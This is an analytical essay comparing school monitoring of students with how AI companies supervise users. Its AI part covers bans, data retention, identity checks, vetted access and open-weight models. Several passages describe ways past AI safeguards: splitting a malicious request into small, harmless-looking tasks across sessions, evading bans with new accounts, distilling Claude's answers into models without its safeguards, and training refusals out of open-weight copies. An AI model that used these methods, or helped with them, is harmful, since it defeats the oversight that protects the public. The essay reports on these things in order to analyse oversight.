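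The best public figures on false alarms come from one district. In 2025, the Associated Press obtained records of about 1,200 incidents that Gaggle, the company whose software Minneapolis had bought, had flagged in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials had decided that almost two-thirds of them were nothing to worry about, and more than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. That leaves roughly 400 that officials took seriously, or two false alarms for each one. (The records can't show how many students in danger the software missed.)

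Two false alarms for every real concern may be a good trade-off if a counsellor can rule one out with a short conversation, but it is a much worse one if the alert goes to the police. The same investigation described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whom police arrested and held overnight after the software flagged an offensive joke she had made in a chat with friends. Such an arrest seriously harms a student who didn't need help, and other students learn to keep their conversations off school accounts.

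There is even less evidence on whether monitoring keeps students away from forbidden material. Klein reports a Common Sense Media survey of more than 1,300 American teenagers, in which 13% said they had looked at pornography on a school device. Filters and monitoring together clearly let some pornography through, but without an earlier survey there is no way to tell whether monitoring had reduced the number of students who saw it. Scott Wisniewski, an assistant principal in the New Jersey district, told Klein that his district informed students it was tracking them. The district hoped this would discourage them, and it may well discourage some.

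How well screen-viewing software works depends heavily on the teacher. Lucy Collins, a parent in Westchester County, New York, told The Hechinger Report that her 11-year-old son knew which of his teachers used the software. A student who knows this can wait to play games until a class where the teacher doesn't use it. Martina Meijer, who teaches fourth grade in Brooklyn, said her "eyes can't be everywhere." She found that some of her students went to video sites within minutes of sitting down with a laptop, usually while she was working with another small group.

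Software made it easy to see students playing games in class, but teachers still had to find time to respond. Amy Swers, a parent in Maryland, learned near the end of her son's sixth-grade year that he had been doing this, and she asked the school to tell her when it happened. The teacher replied that writing to parents about gaming would mean "sending emails all day every day". A filter, by contrast, can refuse a thousand requests without taking up anyone's time. Supervision works on a few students who are in danger or who persistently break the rules, but much less well when half the class is doing the same thing.

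### Privacy and the Lower Merion lawsuit

The best-known abuse of school monitoring happened in Lower Merion, a school district outside Philadelphia. In February 2010, a high school student's family sued after an administrator confronted him with a photograph his school laptop had taken in his bedroom. The district tracked missing laptops with software that could turn on their cameras remotely, and it had collected tens of thousands of photographs and screenshots. Later that year, the district paid $610,000 to settle this case and another student's.

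Lower Merion's software was not meant for supervising students, so the case provides little evidence about whether alert software is worthwhile. But it shows that a tool bought for another purpose can let school staff see into children's homes. Laird and Venzke cite a study of one state where most school districts reserved an unlimited right to monitor the contents of the laptops they lent out and allowed officials remote access to the cameras and microphones.

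Monitoring records can also leak. In 2025, the school district in Vancouver, Washington, released almost 3,500 student documents flagged by its monitoring software in response to a request from journalists at The Seattle Times and the Associated Press, without removing the students' private information. Students had written about depression and problems at home, among other things, and some had presumably thought nobody else would read it.

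Monitoring burdens some students more than others. Students whose only computer belongs to the school are watched in the evenings and at weekends, while classmates with their own laptops are not. Laird and Venzke also report that some scanning software was more likely to flag words connected with LGBTQ+ students' lives, and that social media monitoring disproportionately flagged posts by students of colour. An alert that reveals a student's sexuality to a school or a parent can harm the student even if everyone who handles it means well.

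Laird and Venzke suggested that schools collect combined figures wherever possible, such as the problematic sites that several students are visiting, and rely more on adults who coach children in person. Combined figures would often be enough to deal with workarounds, since a technician who sees that 40 students have started using the same unknown site can block it without knowing their names. But they can't identify a student searching for ways to commit suicide, so a school that monitors students to prevent suicide has to intrude much more than one that only wants to find proxies.

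### Taking the devices away

In 2026, some districts tried a third response and removed the devices. The Hechinger Report describes districts that moved almost entirely away from classroom technology, especially in the earliest grades. In April, Los Angeles, which in 2013 had planned to give every student an iPad, became the largest of these districts to make the change. Districts in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Oklahoma also removed devices or cut back on them. Sixteen states introduced bills to evaluate educational technology or limit students' screen time, and in May the US surgeon general encouraged schools to use screens less.

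Distraction was the main complaint. In a 2025 Education Week survey of more than 1,200 educators, 56% called off-task behaviour on computers a major source of distraction that cut into learning time. One North Carolina district audited its students' screen use and calculated that distraction took up the equivalent of 31 school days a year, according to The Wall Street Journal. Students don't need a workaround to play a game on a site that the school allows, so better filters would have solved only part of the problem. Closer supervision would not have solved it easily either, for the reasons that Swers's correspondent gave. Molly Esquivel, a sixth-grade teacher in California, objected that schools had introduced the devices and then made the resulting trouble "the teachers' problem".

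Removing the devices also has drawbacks. Some teachers must prepare students for state tests taken on computers, and some districts have contracts that require a certain amount of use. Erica Boyce, who teaches special education in New York, said that her students were excited to read with an app, and that computer tests saved her marking time and showed her what to reteach. Kelly May-Vollmar, who runs a California school district, thought that distraction came from badly designed lessons. Michelle Rogers, a California reading teacher, wanted schools to compromise by bringing back computer labs. These would be much like the room Senator Leahy described in 2000, where an adult can see every screen.

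Lower Merion considered all three responses within a few months. In a district of about 8,600 students, more than 600 parents signed a petition over its policy of giving every student a device. The school board still ended a rule that had let families opt out. The superintendent later promised stronger filters and "real-time control and oversight" for teachers, and the district began to consider removing devices from kindergarten through second grade. Parents had asked for closer monitoring of students' laptops, and the district was again planning it, sixteen years after the lawsuit over its cameras.

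In September 2026, the two largest American districts restricted AI. New York City announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students, Education Week reported that month. Under England's guidance, each school instead decides which AI tools to approve, and its monitoring system records what the tools produce. Students in many American schools still have laptops. To enforce the bans on those laptops, districts will have to block AI sites one by one or as a category, and some students will look for a site that the filter doesn't block.

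## How AI companies supervise their users

Schools need adults or extra software to watch what students do, but an AI company that hosts its own model already receives everything its users type. Its main difficulty is finding the few conversations that need attention among millions of ordinary ones.

### From a flag to a ban

Much of this supervision happens after the model has answered. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for possible violence in ChatGPT conversations. Automated systems scan what users write and upload. A trained reviewer then examines each flagged account or conversation, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer study, or decide that the violation warrants a ban. OpenAI also closes a banned user's other accounts and tries to stop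 them from opening new ones. Banned users can appeal. If the conversations show an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI tells the police.

Companies also have milder responses. OpenAI can warn users or limit their access, and it considers whether they have broken the rules before, according to its *Transparency and content moderation*. Anthropic also warns users, including customers who connect their own software to Claude through an API (application programming interface). Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that warnings to these customers depend on the amount of rule-breaking across the whole account, not on a single prompt.

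Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, according to its *Platform Security* (2025), and 690,000 in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The January 2026 edition gives 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, and the July 2026 edition gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026.

The totals behind this eightfold rise include people who broke the terms of service or signed up from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, so the rise doesn't mean that people misused Claude eight times as much. The latest figure works out to about 63,000 bans a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 1,300 reviewers working eight hours every day, so software presumably decides most cases.

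### Linking requests together

Some misuse can't be detected from a single exchange. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps on which Claude played most of the people. Users saw about three invented profiles for every real one and paid to keep talking. Claude wrote roughly 2.4 million messages in two weeks. The operator's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the charges. The operator didn't need a jailbreak, so patching jailbreaks would not have stopped the scheme.

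In another case, a user in Iran was building software to spy on people. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks across separate sessions.

A company has to keep conversations for a while to notice such patterns. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, an AI company does not keep some business customers' prompts or the model's answers. On June 9, 2026, the day it released Fable 5, Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models and began keeping those models' prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives two reasons. Some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work, and larger operations, such as state espionage, show up only across many requests.

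By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. If automated systems flag one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access goes into a log that they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

### What the companies publish

Anthropic published misuse reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026, and OpenAI publishes similar ones. Anthropic's investigators ban accounts and, according to the company's *Threat Intelligence*, also try to work out who is behind the misuse and share what they learn with governments and other companies where relevant.

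*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the users had sought help with malware. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or possible harm. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They chose accounts they knew enough about to analyse, so the sample is not representative.

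The number of techniques a user tried was a poor measure of risk. The clearest sign of a dangerous user was a request for help moving through a network the user had already entered. Anthropic expanded its classifiers and probes to look for such signs. Some American school districts similarly use alerts about blocked sites to decide what else to block.

AI companies can also ban users when the model's answers did little harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes users who appeared to have links to the Chinese government. One asked ChatGPT who funded an X account that criticised that government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. The model returned only public information, but OpenAI banned the users because of what they seemed to be doing with it.

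These reports are useful evidence of the kinds of misuse that occur, but not of how common they are, because a company can describe only what it has found and chooses which cases to publish.

### Identity checks

A banned user can open another account under a new name, so companies have begun asking some users to prove who they are. By April 2025, OpenAI had introduced identity checks for organisations that use its API. An analyst quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) pointed out that these checks verified the organisation, not each person using its account.

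Anthropic began verifying the identity of some Claude users in April 2026. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* quotes Anthropic as saying the checks help it prevent abuse, enforce its rules and meet legal obligations. Users show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can consult them when it needs to, for example during an appeal. Anthropic's *Identity verification* states that the company does not use the images to train models. By September, Anthropic could require a check when an account showed signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it banned accounts that failed.

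### More access for vetted users

A company that knows who its users are can also block less. Differential access means giving defenders better access to powerful AI than attackers have. Its advocates argue that AI companies usually consider how someone could misuse an ability but forget to consider who needs it for protection. Like Katie Moussouris, who criticised Fable 5's safeguards, they warn that refusing everyone leaves defenders worse off than attackers who use an open-weight model. Attackers may also steal a model, or build their own if they work for a government.

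On this view, access should depend on both what a tool can do and who is using it. A company can offer a low-risk tool to everyone, a riskier one to vetted defenders, and the most dangerous to a select few. However, strict vetting favours organisations that are already well protected. Hospitals and schools suffer frequent attacks, but many lack the staff to use restricted tools safely. Advocates suggest helping them indirectly by giving access to the companies that write or protect their software.

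Anthropic followed this approach in June 2026 when it released Mythos 5 only to vetted partners and gave the public Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos had written an exploit for a known Windows flaw in 31 minutes during testing. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reported that the partner group had recently grown to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries.

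Anthropic now has two standing programs through which vetted organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2, released in November. One is for security teams and the other is for life scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that security teams can also apply for advanced cyber abilities on some of the company's less capable models.

Daybreak, OpenAI's program for security work, has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk, and whether the work would help protect others. Since September 1, individual members have had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

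Vetting users helps when a classifier can't tell a defender's request from an attacker's. If a company knows that a request comes from a hospital's security team, it has some evidence that the purpose is defensive. Schools give teachers wider permissions than students for a similar reason.

A stolen API key gives a criminal the customer's access, just as a stolen password gives a student the teacher's. One criminal group stole keys from an AI vendor and then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. Anthropic says the group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time.

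### Planned or improvised?

The dates of the supervision measures and the companies' stated reasons suggest that companies added them only partly because jailbreaks kept getting past their safeguards. If that had been the only reason, the measures should have followed those failures.

| Measure | When | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bans by Anthropic | By late 2024 | Enforcing its rules in general |
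| Identity checks on some Claude users | April 2026 | Abuse, rule enforcement and legal obligations |
| 30-day retention for Anthropic's strongest models | June 2026 | Misuse that shows only across many requests |
| Mythos 5 for vetted partners only | June 2026 | The model's abilities in cybersecurity and biology |
| Monitoring of data that customers store themselves | Announced August and September 2026 | Customers' objections to retention |

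Anthropic was already banning accounts in large numbers before it invited the public to attack its first classifiers in February 2025. Jailbreaks were common by then, so some of those bans may have been a response to them, but Anthropic was supervising users before those classifiers failed. The retention rule is the measure most clearly connected with jailbreaks. Anthropic introduced it on the day it released Fable 5, before the public could attack the model, to prepare for a kind of attack it already knew about.

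Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos 5 had a different purpose, which was to let some people use abilities that its safeguards would otherwise have blocked. Companies would also need to supervise users to guard against schemes such as the fake dating apps, even if no jailbreak ever worked. As in schools, workarounds were one of several reasons for supervision.

### Privacy and wrongful bans

Many business customers objected to the retention rule. Forrester noted that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. It added that the 30-day period matched one in a White House order on sharing new models with the government, which made safety monitoring and possible government access seem related. The match is weak evidence of such access, because the order concerned models before their release, not customers' conversations. But a bank or law firm may have a duty to keep its clients'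 information from any outsider, even a careful one.

Supervision may also discourage people from asking legitimate questions. A journalist studying extremists, or someone ashamed of an illness, may not want to risk a stranger reading the conversation. Strict rules about who can read it will reassure only people who know about them and trust the company. This effect is hard to measure because there is no record of the questions people decided not to ask.

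Wrongful bans are easier to count, though only roughly. In the second half of 2024, Anthropic overturned about one ban for every 24 appeals. In the first half of 2026, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about one for every ten appeals. If the same share of all bans in that later period had been wrong, about 1.2 million would have been mistakes. The true number is probably much lower, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. It could still be well above 42,000, because some innocent users will have given up or moved to another company, and reviewers can wrongly reject an appeal.

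Appeals help, but a user may lose working time while waiting for an answer. Anthropic also sometimes puts a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity, which cuts off members whose own accounts are in good standing.

Biology is especially hard to supervise because dangerous research and protective research can be nearly identical. In its September report, Anthropic described five cases of scientists whose work could have supported biological weapons. It banned the accounts but did not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names and institutions to protect them.

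### Harm before review and accounts after a ban

Supervision after the fact can come too late. One activist used stolen API keys for a month to attack European political parties and media, and took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform. In another operation, criminals stole a software company's data within hours of first gaining access, so a review the next morning would not have prevented the theft.

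The companies respond by combining supervision with blocking. In a case Anthropic discovered in May 2026, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Classifiers blocked this work on all but Anthropic's weakest models, which limited the help the researcher got, and the project lasted long enough for investigators to find it.

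Users may return even after a timely ban. Also in May, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. The operator returned within days and was soon using accounts registered to new identities. After Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts run by operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second group.

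Companies try to make it harder for banned users to return by checking identities and by tracing accounts to a single organisation so they can ban them together. These measures should stop casual offenders more often than people with money and stolen documents. A student, by contrast, usually has one school account and cannot simply register another.

The Tumbler Ridge case shows how much can depend on what a company does besides banning a user. OpenAI's systems flagged a Canadian teenager's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and the company banned it for violating its usage policy. Reviewers decided the case did not meet the threshold for telling the police. About eight months later, police allege, the same person killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports. The suspect had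 got around the ban with a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police named the suspect, according to Ground News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*.

Nobody can know whether calling the police would have prevented the attack. OpenAI had detected the first account before the attack, so the weaknesses were in how it decided whom to tell and how it searched for other accounts. It promised to improve both. In April 2026, the company said that its criteria for contacting the police could be met even if a user never mentioned a target, a method or a time.

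### Customers who store their own data

The platform for life scientists was hard to supervise for another reason. Its users continued to reach Claude through Anthropic's partners with zero data retention, so the company had little stored content to examine. In such a case, a company can still check each exchange automatically, but it can't search for patterns over several weeks.

OpenAI proposed a way around this in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Its system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across a customer's requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or in storage that only the customer can unlock. OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of a problem but cannot read the conversation. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers (*OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic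 requires data logs*, 2026).

Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, after consulting more than 100 customers. Its software examines a rolling window of recent traffic held in storage the customer controls. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that warnings go to the customer, whose staff investigate, and that no Anthropic employee needs to review them.

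This should work well when the customer is the victim. A bank whose API key has been stolen, for example, has every reason to act. It would work badly if the customer were misusing the model or knowingly selling access to people Anthropic had banned. OpenAI's design handles these cases better because OpenAI receives enough information to act itself. Anthropic relies more on choosing its customers carefully, and its real-time classifiers still check requests from customers with zero data retention.

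There is also a temporary gap in supervision, because Anthropic lets eligible customers use its Fable models without retention while it rolls out the new system. Some vetted security customers can also use Mythos 5.2, its most powerful model, without retention, which puts them among the customers Anthropic monitors least.

### The teacher and the reviewer

A teacher who finds a student playing a game knows something about the student and can ask what is going on. The teacher can explain why the game is a problem, move the student to another seat or call a parent, and see the next day whether that helped. If the first response is too gentle, the class usually loses only a little time.

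A reviewer at an AI company has the user's words and account records but has never met the user, so it is harder to judge what the user intends, and a mistake in either direction can be serious. The reviewer also has little opportunity to teach the user. ChatGPT can direct a distressed user to a crisis service, and OpenAI may notify a teenager's parents if their accounts are linked to the teenager's, but most of the company's other responses restrict the user.

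Companies have some advantages over teachers. Their software can scan every conversation on the service and compare thousands of accounts, while a teacher helping one group of children cannot see the other screens. A company can also refuse to serve someone, whereas a school generally has to keep educating a student who breaks the rules. The school therefore continues to see that student, but a company loses sight of a banned user unless it finds the person's new account or passes the case to someone else.

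### Models outside the company's view

Patches and user bans don't affect an open-weight model that somebody has already downloaded, just as a school's filter doesn't affect a student's phone on a mobile connection. The user can even train the downloaded copy to stop refusing requests.

Some users Anthropic banned were already running their own models. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform ran on models installed on local computers, so banning the consultant ended Claude's help with the engineering but did not stop the surveillance.

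Open-weight models differ from phones in two ways. A school can ask students to hand in their phones at the door, but no company can collect every copy of an open-weight model. A phone also reaches the same web as a laptop, while the best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. How much a company can achieve by supervising its own users depends largely on the size of this capability gap.

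Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October.

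Even six months can be valuable if vetted organisations use the time to find and repair flaws before anyone can download an equally skilled model. If the October gap also applied to Mythos 5, released in June, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills would appear around the turn of the year.

Poor supervision can shorten the gap. In its September report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese AI companies of secretly using Claude's answers to train their own models. It attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Moonshot alone. Anthropic found that a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about dangerous subjects, and that it does not inherit Claude's safeguards.

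Developers of open-weight models have to take most of their precautions before release. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the precaution removed about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot released the weights on November 4, so anyone with enough computing power can now train a copy on the omitted material.
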